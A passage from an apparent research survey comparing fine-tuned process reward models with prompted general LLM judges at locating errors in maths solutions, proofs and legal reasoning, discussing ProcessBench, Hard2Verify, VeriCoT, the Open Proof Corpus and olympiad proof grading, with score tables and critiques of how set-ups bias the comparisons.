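The main objection to PRMBench is that GPT-4o wrote the faults. Volunteers checked a tenth of the items and found over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable, but a plausible fault may still differ from those that solvers make on their own. Mukherjee and colleagues compared the two kinds. Given the full solution, GPT-4o classified 75% of steps correctly in GSM8K solutions with inserted errors, and 54% in solutions that were wrong to begin with. PRMBench scores may therefore overstate how well detectors find natural errors. GPT-4o may also have an advantage at recognising faults that it wrote.

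The judges in these tests date from early 2025 or before, and newer models outperform all of them, so the scores are a poor guide to the current gap between judges and specialists. The effect of the training labels should last longer, since a PRM trained to accept every true step will keep accepting redundant ones however large it is.

### Irrelevant premises in legal arguments

Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning*, studied errors that models made without being prompted to. Four models answered multiple-choice questions on US civil procedure, with the relevant rules supplied. People examined 537 steps from 120 solutions and sorted the errors into misinterpretations, factual hallucinations and irrelevant premises. The study counted a premise as irrelevant if it didn't help to answer the question or might divert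 the reasoning, even if it was true.

They found 115 misinterpretations but only 8 irrelevant premises, or 1.5% of the steps. This is close to the 1.4% in REVEAL, although the two studies cover different subjects and define relevance differently.

The count is low partly because the categories overlap. In one question, Marla is from Montana and is taking a two-year course in Denver, with no definite plans to leave. Many models concluded that her legal home was still Montana because the course lasts only two years. The course length is true, but the legal test is whether she intends to stay indefinitely, and open-ended plans satisfy it. This error resembles the one involving inches in the rope problem, where a conclusion is based on a true premise that doesn't support it. It also fits the study's definition of a misinterpretation, which includes misapplying a legal rule.

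The detector was GPT-4o, prompted in separate calls to look for errors in general, misinterpretations and irrelevant premises. To find hallucinations, it wrote questions about the facts in a step in one call and answered them from the source text in another. A final call merged the findings. Mishra and colleagues first required the detector to give the same error label as people did, but it often confused irrelevant premises with misinterpretations. They then asked it for explanations as well, and people judged whether its explanations matched their own.

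By that standard, the detector caught 115 of the 132 faulty steps and passed 361 of the 405 sound ones. Only 8 steps had irrelevant premises, so these figures are almost no evidence of how well it detects that type of error. The results also depend on which model is prompted. On one model's solutions, the detector passed 86% of the sound steps with GPT-4o but only about 21% with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

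The detector could not tell when a correct conclusion was drawn from incomplete premises. People found only one such case in the 120 solutions, so this weakness hardly affected the results. They might have found more if the solvers had needed to justify an answer instead of choosing one from a list. The study did not test a fine-tuned detector.

### Writing out the missing premises

A logic solver can decide whether an argument is complete, provided that something first translates it into formal statements. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, do this for ordinary text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translates each step into first-order logic, and Z3, the solver that FoVer also uses, compares it with everything the method has accepted so far. There are three possible results:

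- The step follows from the accepted statements, and the method accepts it.
- The step contradicts them, and the method reports an error.
- The accepted statements do not settle the matter, and Claude looks for additional premises in the source text or in common sense.

If the new premises are consistent with the accepted statements and the step now follows, the method adds these premises to the list. If the step still doesn't follow, it is "ungrounded", the formal counterpart of a missing premise.

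In one example, Charlie was born in 2005, and a step claims that he is at most 18 in 2023. This doesn't follow from his birth year until Claude adds a rule linking the two:

$$\forall x,y:\ \text{age}(x,y)\le y-\text{birthYear}(x)$$

The solver can then derive an upper limit of 2023 − 2005 = 18. Feng and colleagues write that a claim of "at most 15" would contradict this rule, but the rule only sets an upper limit, so the age could still be 15 or less. The correct verdict would be "ungrounded."

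VeriCoT can fill a gap in an argument, as the judges in the olympiad study did when they silently repaired proofs, but it lists each premise it adds so that a reader can reject it. A language model can also review the premises as an optional step. It rated 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises acceptable but only 77% to 81% necessary, so VeriCoT itself sometimes adds irrelevant premises.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on logic puzzles, biomedical questions and tax law. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

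| Test | Solutions that passed | Passed without added premises | Right answers if passed | Right answers if failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic) | 45.2% | 3.3% | 94% | 61% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 25.3% | 2.9% | 84% | 80% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 0.6% | 87% | 79% |

Almost no solutions passed without added premises, which suggests that ordinary reasoning leaves a lot unstated. Passing was good evidence of a right answer on the logic puzzles but weak evidence on the biomedical questions. Most solutions in law and biomedicine failed, usually with an ungrounded step, yet about 80% of the failed solutions had the right answer. Some of these failures must come from real gaps in the reasoning and others from faulty translations, but the test can't distinguish them because it has no human labels for the steps.

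When Claude revised its solutions using the solver's feedback, the pass rate on the logic puzzles rose to about 60%, but the share of correct answers fell from 75.8% to about 74%. Passing therefore depends partly on how explicitly a solution is written, not only on whether its reasoning is correct.

### Where the training labels are

PRM800K already labels many redundant steps as neutral, but most PRMs trained on it ignore the distinction and learn to approve these steps. Song and colleagues suggest using fewer neutral steps in training. Giving these steps a separate label would be more direct, and Pisano and Navigli's planning data already does something similar by giving valid detours a lower score.

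Formal proofs like those behind *LeanPRM* are the best source of data on missing premises, but they don't cover most arguments in ordinary prose. FG-PRM's synthetic data covers neither irrelevant nor missing premises.

Labels are scarcest for true but irrelevant premises that mislead a solver in ordinary prose. REVEAL has only about 47 irrelevant steps of any kind, and the legal study has 8. At the legal study's rate, collecting 1,000 examples would require reading about 15,000 solutions. Its annotators took 30 to 60 minutes per solution, so the work would take 7,500 to 15,000 hours.

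## Results on maths problems with a final answer

Labels are easier to get for maths problems with a single final answer than for most other reasoning, so most direct comparisons of specialists and prompted judges use such problems. The usual test is ProcessBench. Its 3,400 solutions cover four levels of difficulty, with 400 for grade-school problems from GSM8K, 1,000 for problems from MATH, and 1,000 for each of two olympiad sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters wrote the solutions. These average about five steps on GSM8K and eight or nine on the olympiad sets, so a detector has to choose among more steps on harder problems.

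Scores below are average balanced F1 unless stated otherwise. Each set has equal weight in the average, although some contain few correct solutions (Omni-MATH has 241). By a rough calculation, an average near 75 has a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, so a lead of a point or two may be due to chance.

### The same model, prompted and trained

Zheng and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 19.9 as a prompted judge with a vote over eight runs, and 56.5 as a step classifier trained on PRM800K. The whole gain came from locating errors in flawed solutions. On GSM8K, the judge accepted every correct solution but located only 15.5% of first errors, while the classifier accepted 95.3% of correct solutions and located 53.1% of first errors.

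A lack of mathematical ability can't explain the judge's result. The same model solves 83.6% of a 500-problem sample from MATH, according to Rahman and colleagues, yet it located only 14.8% of the errors in MATH solutions. It could also give a readable verdict, at least on correct solutions, since it accepted 99% of those on GSM8K in a single run. Because the judge approved almost everything, some of the 37-point gain probably comes from learning what the task is, including that the right response is often to report an error.

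Tuning a model to solve maths problems seems to make it worse at detecting errors. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is the same size, scored 36.8 with a single answer, about 20 points below the trained classifier. The pattern also holds at 72 billion parameters, where the maths-tuned model scored 45.5 and the general one 61.2.

A second pair of scores helps distinguish learning the task from learning to find errors. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which already followed the judging instructions fairly well. The prompted scores in the table come from a vote over eight runs.

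| Problem set | 7B, prompted | 7B, trained | Gain | 14B, prompted | 14B, trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 26.8 | 68.2 | 41.4 | 69.3 | 72.0 | 2.7 |
| MATH | 25.7 | 62.6 | 36.9 | 53.3 | 67.9 | 14.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 14.2 | 50.7 | 36.5 | 45.0 | 64.5 | 19.5 |
| Omni-MATH | 12.7 | 44.3 | 31.6 | 41.3 | 65.7 | 24.4 |

The task is the same at every level, so learning the task should help on easy problems as well as hard ones. The 7B model's gains look like this. The 14B model gained almost nothing on grade-school problems and 24 points on the hardest set, which looks more like an improvement in finding errors. (A larger model, Qwen3-32B, made its training labels, so some of that skill may have come from the larger model.)

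Some models fail to produce output in the required format. With a single answer, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct accepted 20% of the correct GSM8K solutions and located none of the errors. Random guesses would have located some, so most of its outputs probably contained no usable step number. One small model in *LeanPRM* produced well-formed labels for fewer than one in five solutions before training. In contrast, an 8-billion-parameter model in the same paper scored 79.5 on ProcessBench before training, and training changed that score by at most 0.4.

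Training can also change how strict a judge is. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) describes a way to adjust strictness without training, by altering the judge's hidden states as it works. Qwen3-8B reached 72.3 with this method and its long reasoning switched off, about the same as with a vote over four runs.

#### Training or thinking

Newer base models can reason at length before they answer, which gives training a harder baseline to beat. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning verifiers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B. The verifier judges one step at a time, given the problem, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, and the later steps. It writes four checks for each step: whether the step fits what came before, whether later steps use it sensibly, whether it is valid in itself, and whether it helps solve the problem. They trained the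 verifiers first on errors that a 235-billion-parameter model had inserted and analysed, then with reinforcement learning on difficult PRM800K examples.

The larger verifier scored 75.8. In *LSR-Ben*, Qwen3-14B scored 59.4 when prompted with thinking off and 76.0 with thinking on. The smaller verifier scored 74.3, and Qwen3-4B scored 73.6 when prompted with thinking on. For the 14B model, training therefore added about 16 points over prompting with thinking off, but nothing over prompting with thinking on.

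Neither option is cheap. The smaller verifier processes about 19,000 tokens per problem, while the thinking judges could write up to 32,768.

Without the later steps, an early version of GPRM's smaller verifier fell from 72.3 to 56.3. Ordinary step classifiers can't use later steps either, which may explain part of the gap between them and the judges.

### Specialists against the best general models

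In December 2024, fine-tuned PRMs clearly did not beat the best general model available. Zheng and colleagues found that three PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels scored between 26.6 and 31.5, and the best of the other published PRMs scored 42.1. Their own PRM800K classifier scored 56.5, close to GPT-4o at 61.9 but well below QwQ-32B-Preview at 71.5 and o1-mini at 87.9.

The next table shows where the differences lay and includes a 2026 specialist for comparison. Each cell gives the percentage of first errors located, then the percentage of correct solutions accepted.

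| Detector | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd classifier | 32.4 / 91.7 | 18.0 / 82.0 | 15.0 / 71.1 | 14.2 / 73.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 61.8 / 82.9 | 43.8 / 69.2 | 17.9 / 31.9 | 14.0 / 41.9 |
| PRM800K classifier | 53.1 / 95.3 | 48.0 / 90.1 | 35.7 / 87.3 | 29.8 / 86.3 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0 / 91.2 | 54.4 / 76.6 | 45.8 / 58.4 | 45.2 / 65.6 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, vote over eight | 81.6 / 95.3 | 78.1 / 79.3 | 61.4 / 54.6 | 55.7 / 68.0 |
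| o1-mini | 88.9 / 97.9 | 83.5 / 95.1 | 80.2 / 95.6 | 74.8 / 91.7 |
| GPRM-14B (2026) | 62.3 / 93.4 | 72.2 / 88.0 | 70.8 / 77.4 | 72.5 / 78.3 |

On Omni-MATH, GPT-4o found about 50% more errors than the PRM800K classifier, but it also rejected 34% of the correct solutions, while the classifier rejected 14%. Which was more useful depended on how much harm a false alarm would do. Only o1-mini accepted more than 90% of correct solutions at every difficulty level while still finding most of the errors.

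Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted 90.9% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but located only 36.6% of the errors in the flawed ones. So the finding in *LSR-Ben* that general models flag too much and PRMs too little doesn't hold for all the older judges.

The older specialists got much worse as the problems got harder, but this decline has largely disappeared in newer ones. GPRM-14B located a larger share of errors on Omni-MATH than on the easier GSM8K, though it isn't clear why. It is still well behind o1-mini on GSM8K, where it located 62.3% of errors and o1-mini located 88.9%.

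#### Scores since 2024

In 2025 the Qwen team's specialists closed much of the gap. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, trained on labels where Monte Carlo estimates and a judge agreed, scored 73.5, and the 72-billion-parameter version scored 78.3. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) lists the larger model's scores as 87.3 on GSM8K, 80.6 on MATH, 74.3 on OlympiadBench and 71.1 on Omni-MATH. It beat GPT-4o on all four sets and QwQ-32B-Preview on all but GSM8K, where QwQ scored 88.0, but it trailed o1-mini on all four.

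The broadest comparison from 2026 is the one in *LSR-Ben*, which tested general models with and without thinking. None of these scores use voting.

| General model, prompted | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.4 | 84.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.4 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.3 | 75.7 |
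| Qwen3-4B | 54.1 | 73.6 |

The best specialist in the same comparison was still Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, at 78.3, followed by Universal-PRM-7B at 77.8. Gemini 3.8 Flash therefore led the specialists by about 6 points. GenPRM's largest verifier, from 2025, had reached 82.6 with a vote over eight runs. Measured against that score, Gemini's lead would be less than 2 points, but the specialist would have had eight attempts to Gemini's one. *LeanPRM* also found commercial models ahead on ProcessBench.

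Prompted general models still lead fine-tuned specialists, but by much less than in 2024, and ProcessBench no longer separates the two well. It also barely separates models of different sizes. With thinking on, the four Qwen3 models score within 3 points of each other, although the largest has eight times as many parameters as the smallest.

It is also odd that GPT-5.5 scored 8 points lower than o1-mini, a small model from 2024. I don't think this shows a decline in the ability to check maths.

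The two scores come from different prompts. The prompt printed in *LSR-Ben* describes the steps as indexed from 0 but labels the first step as step 1. If the ProcessBench runs used the same wording, a judge could find the right step and still return the wrong number. PRMs would not have this problem, because they score each step directly. Disagreement among the annotators may also limit scores near the top of the scale.

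#### Specialists without step labels

Among specialists trained only on outcome labels, scores varied with the type of detector. Nikulkov trained a reward model with two extra loss terms, which pull the score at each token towards the next score and towards the final one. Like Monte Carlo labels, the model's scores reflect how likely the solution is to succeed, not whether the latest step is correct. It averaged 44.9, slightly above an implicit PRM at 43.2. The best outcome-trained classifier from Jia and colleagues scored 40.2.

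*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) concludes that step labels remain particularly important for ProcessBench, after finding Qwen2.5-Math-PRM the strongest model overall in its comparison. That seems right for step classifiers, but written reasoning can apparently make up for much of the missing supervision. The two verifiers in *RefCritic* (2025), which write out their checks, averaged 68 and 77 without step labels. During reinforcement learning, one verifier's responses grew from about 500 to 3,500 tokens and the other's from 3,000 to 8,000.

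### How the set-up tilts the comparison

**Thresholds.** Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold for the two Skywork PRMs on GSM8K, which made the models perform worse on harder problems. Skywork-PRM-7B accepted 31.9% of correct OlympiadBench solutions with this threshold, compared with 48.1% with the best threshold for OlympiadBench. But using the best threshold for every set would raise its average score only from 42.1 to 43.9, so the choice of threshold explains very little of the gap between it and GPT-4o.

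The open judges in the 2024 results voted over eight attempts per solution, while the PRMs, GPT-4o and o1-mini had one attempt. This difference can reverse a ranking. QwQ-32B-Preview beat the PRM800K classifier by 15 points with voting but lost to it by 7 with a single answer. Greedy decoding may have lowered the single-answer score, so a fair estimate of the gap is probably between these two figures. Voting matters less for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which beat the classifier either way.

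Zheng and colleagues removed the problems that PRM800K shares with ProcessBench, because a specialist trained on them could recognise their usual mistakes. But similar problems remain. *LeanPRM* compared two 4-billion-parameter verifiers trained with the same budget, one on PRM800K and one on labels from formal proofs. The PRM800K verifier scored 8.1 points higher on ProcessBench but lower on the four other benchmarks. *LeanPRM* attributes the lead partly to ProcessBench's similarity to PRM800K and partly to the different rules for missing justifications.

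The solutions may also favour some detectors. Qwen models wrote 2,334 of the 3,400 solutions (69%), and most of the specialists here have Qwen base models. Nobody in these comparisons measured whether this helps the specialists. General models may also have an advantage, because ProcessBench has been public since December 2024 and later models could have been trained on its problems or even its labels.

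The same untrained model can get very different scores in different papers. Qwen3-14B, apparently without thinking in both cases, scored 59.4 in *LSR-Ben* and 71.6 in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*. Differences in prompts, sampling or averaging could contribute. The 12-point gap is almost as large as the gain from training the 14B model in the earlier table, so a specialist's lead over a baseline from another paper may be mostly due to differences in set-up.

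### Why best-of-N is a poor test

Before ProcessBench, researchers usually tested PRMs with best-of-N. A solver writes N solutions to a problem, the PRM picks one, and a program checks its final answer. This test is useful, but a PRM can do well on it without locating any errors.

Suppose a solver writes eight solutions to the cosine problem, and five end in 28 and three in 152. A detector that solves the problem itself can pick a solution ending in 152 and get full credit without finding the missing minus sign in the five that end in 28. It gets the same credit if the solution it picks reached 152 through a wrong step. Correct answers would often come from flawed solutions on Omni-MATH, since about half of the ProcessBench solutions to its problems that had the right answer contained an error.

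The results also depend heavily on the solutions available. In the GPRM experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each problem in six maths collections. On average, a single attempt was right 41.0% of the time, and at least one of the eight was right for 61.4% of problems. No detector could choose a correct solution for the other problems. The specialists all scored between 43.1% and 51.0%, and a majority vote scored 48.0%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B also scored 48.0%, only 0.8 points more than Math-PSA-7B, although their ProcessBench scores are 73.5 and 40.3.

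Jia and colleagues' comparison is better controlled, with six classifiers all built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The best-of-N column averages results over three solvers and over 8, 32 and 64 solutions per problem.

| Training method | ProcessBench | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 40.2 | 55.2 |
| PQM | 38.1 | 52.0 |
| Implicit PRM | 32.5 | 49.6 |
| OmegaPRM | 30.8 | 46.1 |
| SCAN | 29.1 | 54.2 |
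| Math-Shepherd | 27.8 | 53.8 |

The weakest-link method ranks first on both tests, but the rankings otherwise differ widely. Math-Shepherd is last at locating errors and third at choosing answers. The rank correlation between the two rankings is 0.14, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. One likely reason for the difference is that Monte Carlo labels train a classifier to predict success, which is what best-of-N measures. But OmegaPRM also uses such labels and is last at choosing answers, so this can't be the only reason.

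The choice of solver can affect the results more than the choice of detector. With 64 solutions per problem, the weakest-link classifier beat a majority vote by 12.6 points when Mistral-7B wrote the solutions and by 0.8 points when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote them.

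## Results on mathematical proofs

A proof problem asks for an argument, so it may have no final answer that a program can compare with a key. Even when it has one, a right answer is weak evidence that the argument is sound. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had experts check the reasoning behind right answers to competition problems. When only valid proofs counted, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, although the models had given similar numbers of right answers.

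The standard for each step is also stricter, because even a true statement counts as wrong if the solver hasn't justified it. Pandit and colleagues describe a solution in which Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equation between polynomials held at one point, then treated it as true everywhere. (By that reasoning, x² and 2x would be the same polynomial, because both equal 4 when x = 2.) The annotators marked the step wrong, but Seed-OSS-36B, a prompted judge from ByteDance, accepted it without mentioning the gap. It also accepted a proof by cases that left out a case.

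Long proofs often contain harmless slips. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore had experts distinguish fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation. They argue that labelling only the first error puts too much weight on trivial slips that come before the fatal one.

### Locating errors in frontier models' solutions

Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues' set of 200 solutions with labelled steps, uses the strict standard. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 generated the solutions to 80 problems from recent competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Annotators marked 42% of the steps as wrong, including steps that build on an earlier error. Only 4 of Claude's 72 solutions were entirely correct.

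In October 2025, Pandit and colleagues tested 23 prompted judges and six PRMs on judging every step, judging the whole solution, and locating the first error. For the whole-solution task, a solution counted as rejected if the detector rejected any of its steps. The table shows balanced F1 for some detectors, with PRMs in the last three rows.

| Detector | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
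|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking on | 52.9 | 70.1 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 26.4 | 46.9 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 42.4 | 57.6 | 32.5 |
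| Universal-PRM-7B | 60.3 | 41.5 | 26.0 |

GPT-5 did best on all three tasks. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best specialist at locating errors, scored little more than half as much as GPT-5 on that task. (Pandit and colleagues describe scores below 50 as worse than random guessing, but that is true only of yes-or-no verdicts. The solutions average about nine steps, so a random guess would seldom land on the first wrong one.)

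The same PRM scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, but the scores of prompted judges dropped just as much between ProcessBench and Hard2Verify. Qwen3-14B with thinking on fell from 76.0 to 37.3, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct fell from 58.0 (a vote over eight runs) to 2.5 (a single answer). Hard2Verify has harder problems, stronger solvers and a stricter rule for unsupported steps, and these results don't show how much each difference contributed. They suggest, however, that the PRM's drop is not specific to fine-tuned models.

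The Qwen PRMs also did about twice as well at locating errors as general Qwen2.5 models of the same size. Those general models do not reason at length before answering, unlike the judges that clearly beat the PRMs. All six PRMs output only scores, so Hard2Verify provides no evidence about specialists that write out their checks.

#### Passing nearly every step

Weak judges fail on Hard2Verify because they approve almost everything. GPT-4.1 had a balanced F1 of 24.7 and a balanced accuracy of 56.2 on single steps. These scores imply that it approved about 98% of sound steps and caught only 14% of wrong ones. By the same calculation, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct located about 1% of first errors. Pandit and colleagues note that judges rank roughly in order of their ability to solve such problems, and suggest that a judge needs a minimum level of that ability.

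The prompt also made a large difference. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was prompted to judge every step and a program picked out the first step it rejected, its score for locating errors rose from 52.5 to 62.8. GPT-5's rose from 69.7 to 75.7, but Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2 to 33.6. Stronger models generally benefited more from this prompt.

More reasoning within a single attempt also helped. Going from low to high reasoning effort raised GPT-OSS-120B's step-level score from 61.5 to 74.6 and GPT-OSS-20B's from 59.7 to 70.9. A majority vote over up to 16 low-effort attempts by the smaller model brought no meaningful gain. Pandit and colleagues think this is because a judge has to work through the steps in order, so one careful reading is better than many rushed ones. The majority may also outvote the few attempts that catch a subtle error.

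### A small judge trained on whole-proof verdicts

The Open Proof Corpus tests a specialist that reasons before giving its verdict. It contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 problems, mostly from school-level olympiads. Thirteen experts with olympiad experience marked the proofs correct or incorrect. About 10% of the proofs had two graders, who agreed on 90.4% of them.

Dekoninck and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train R1-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, on 1,733 of these proofs, rewarding it when its verdict matched the human one. The main test set has 292 proofs of other problems. A second set has 560 proofs of undergraduate problems from the Putnam competition. The table shows plain accuracy for one attempt and for a vote over five attempts.

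| Judge | School level, one / vote | Undergraduate, one / vote | Cost of judging the 292 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3 / 90.8 | 83.6 / 84.0 | $117.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4 / 88.1 | 70.9 / 76.7 | $135.47 |
| o4-mini | 83.8 / 85.3 | 83.8 / 85.1 | $29.57 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 81.8 / 84.6 | – | $3.79 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.8 / 88.1 | 75.0 / 77.0 | – |
| R1-Qwen3-8B, untrained | 70.7 / 71.3 | 72.1 / 72.4 | – |
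| GPT-4.1 | 61.4 / 60.8 | – | $20.33 |

(Since 64% of the school-level proofs are wrong, a judge that rejected everything would score 64%, more than GPT-4.1.)

On school-level proofs, training added 13.1 points with one attempt and 16.8 with the vote. The trained model then matched Gemini 2.5 Pro and came within 3 points of GPT-5, a gap that could be due to chance with only 292 proofs. It is also much smaller, so it should cost far less to run. But Qwen3-235B-A22B judged the whole set for under $4 without fine-tuning, and with voting it was only 3.5 points behind.

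Dekoninck and colleagues warn that the training and test proofs come from the same distribution, which may inflate the trained model's score. The results on undergraduate problems support this concern. They had tried to exclude these problems from training, but a bug let in a few, which made up 5% of the data. On the undergraduate proofs, most of the gain from training disappeared, leaving 2.9 points with one attempt and 4.6 with the vote. Dekoninck and colleagues still call the improvement notable, and the trained model remained level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but GPT-5 was now 7 points ahead with voting.

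None of this is evidence about locating errors, because the labels and verdicts cover whole proofs.

Providing a reference solution made little difference to most of these judges' accuracy. It lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 0.3 points and the trained model's by 0.7, and raised the untrained model's by 4.7. Dekoninck and colleagues found none of these changes statistically significant. This makes it less likely that the judges' scores depended on official solutions in their training data.

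### Judges marking their own proofs

A model that judges its own proof may repeat the mistake it made when writing the proof. Dekoninck and colleagues compared how well four models judged their own proofs and one another's. The last column shows averages calculated from their figures.

| Judge | Accuracy on its own proofs | Average on the others' proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4 | 86.4 |
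| o4-mini | 81.3 | 84.7 |
| o3 | 76.9 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 84.4 | 80.3 |

Each accuracy has a margin of error of 3 to 5 points, so only the differences for Gemini and o3 are large enough to be meaningful. The difference for o3 probably didn't arise because its proofs are unusually hard to judge, since Gemini judged 91.6% of them correctly.

On Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro also missed more errors in its own solutions than in those by GPT-5 or Claude. But GPT-5 missed Gemini's errors most often too, so those errors may be subtler. Gemini also accepted more of the correct steps in its own solutions (92.9%) than in GPT-5's (85.1%).

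Pandit and colleagues also compared the share of steps each model got right as a solver with the share it judged correctly in the same solutions. The second share was higher on nearly all problems, which they take as a hopeful sign that judges may not need to be as strong as the solvers they check. This is a low bar, though, because a judge that approves every step is right about exactly the steps the solver got right, and so matches the solver's share without catching any errors.

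### Marks out of seven

Olympiad graders give each proof a mark from 0 to 7, so a judge has to decide how serious each fault is. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested this on 48 solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). They made the solutions by putting errors into correct proofs. Their main measure is quadratic weighted kappa:

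$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here O is the number of solutions that get mark i from the experts and mark j from the judge, and E is the number expected if the two sets of marks were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Because the difference between marks is squared, a four-mark difference counts 16 times as much as a one-mark difference. Agreement between two human experts was 0.76.

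To train specialists, Ospanov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 200 flawed solutions to problems from four competitions, each solution written to earn a particular mark. They fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models on these solutions and tested them with thinking off. With a reference solution and marking scheme in the prompt, fine-tuning raised the 9-billion-parameter model from 0.02 to 0.35 and the 27-billion-parameter model from 0.36 to 0.47.

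These gains are less impressive than they look. The untuned scores match those in a follow-up experiment on the six USAMO 2025 problems, so the test evidently used the same problems. The training data included flawed solutions to all six, and when Ospanov and colleagues left these solutions out of training, the smaller model reached only 0.23. It is unclear whether the test used the human-made solutions or synthetic ones. In the main evaluation, where thinking was on by default, the untuned 9-billion-parameter model scored 0.31 on the human-made solutions and 0.53 on synthetic ones. Turning thinking on therefore worked about as well as fine-tuning, or considerably better, depending on which solutions the test used.

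Larger untuned models did better still. On the human-made solutions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 0.63 and GPT-5 averaged 0.56, both well short of the experts. Without the reference solution and marking scheme, the fine-tuned models scored 0.07 and 0.06, barely above chance.

ProofBench is a fairer test of the training because models wrote its proofs and nobody inserted errors. Ospanov and colleagues removed any overlap with the training data. With reference solutions and marking schemes, fine-tuning raised the smaller model's score from 0.70 to 0.79 and the larger one's from 0.80 to 0.81. Training on synthetic errors therefore helped the smaller model detect natural ones, but the larger model had little left to gain on this measure.

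#### When a marking scheme misleads

The marking scheme made some prompted judges worse. For example, one flawed proof about sharing cupcakes deserved a 0. Without the scheme, Kimi-K2.5, an open model, gave it an average of 0.69 over 16 attempts and listed six major faults. With the scheme, the model gave the proof full marks every time.

The proof used the right theorem and followed the expected outline, but it started from a wrong definition. Ospanov and colleagues explain that a weaker judge goes through the grading scheme line by line and credits anything that resembles the description, without carrying the early error forward to the steps that depend on it.

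Voting did not correct this leniency. Gemini 3 Pro's 16 attempts agreed with one another on 38 of the 48 solutions, and a majority vote left its score at about 0.45. Ospanov and colleagues instead had the model argue for each of the eight possible marks, then rate how sound each argument was. This raised Gemini's score to 0.63 and the untuned Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.30 to 0.57. For the Qwen model, this procedure raised the score more than fine-tuning did, although the two tests may have used different solutions.

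### Undergraduate and doctoral proofs

*AdvancedMathBench*, from July 2026, tests the most recent models in these comparisons. It has 888 proofs for undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. Kong and colleagues first scored only whether each judge correctly called a proof valid or invalid. They then had GPT-OSS-120B compare the judge's explanation with the experts' analysis, and gave credit only if both the verdict and the explanation were right.

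| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 54.4 | 51.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2 | 38.7 | 55.0 | 47.9 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 95.2 | 38.7 | 55.0 | 46.4 |

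Claude Opus 4.8 was better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro at writing proofs for undergraduate problems and equally good on doctoral ones, but it accepted most of the invalid proofs it judged. Requiring a correct explanation lowered balanced F1 by 9 points on average, so judges rejected some invalid proofs for wrong or incomplete reasons. Verdict-only scores, like those from the Open Proof Corpus, probably overstate how well judges find the actual error.

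These proofs are also unusually hard to judge, because Kong and colleagues kept those on which repeated checks by Intern-S2-Preview-35B disagreed and dropped the obvious ones. This selection may help explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro did so much worse here than on the olympiad proofs in the study by Naik and colleagues. It also puts Intern-S2-Preview-35B at a disadvantage.

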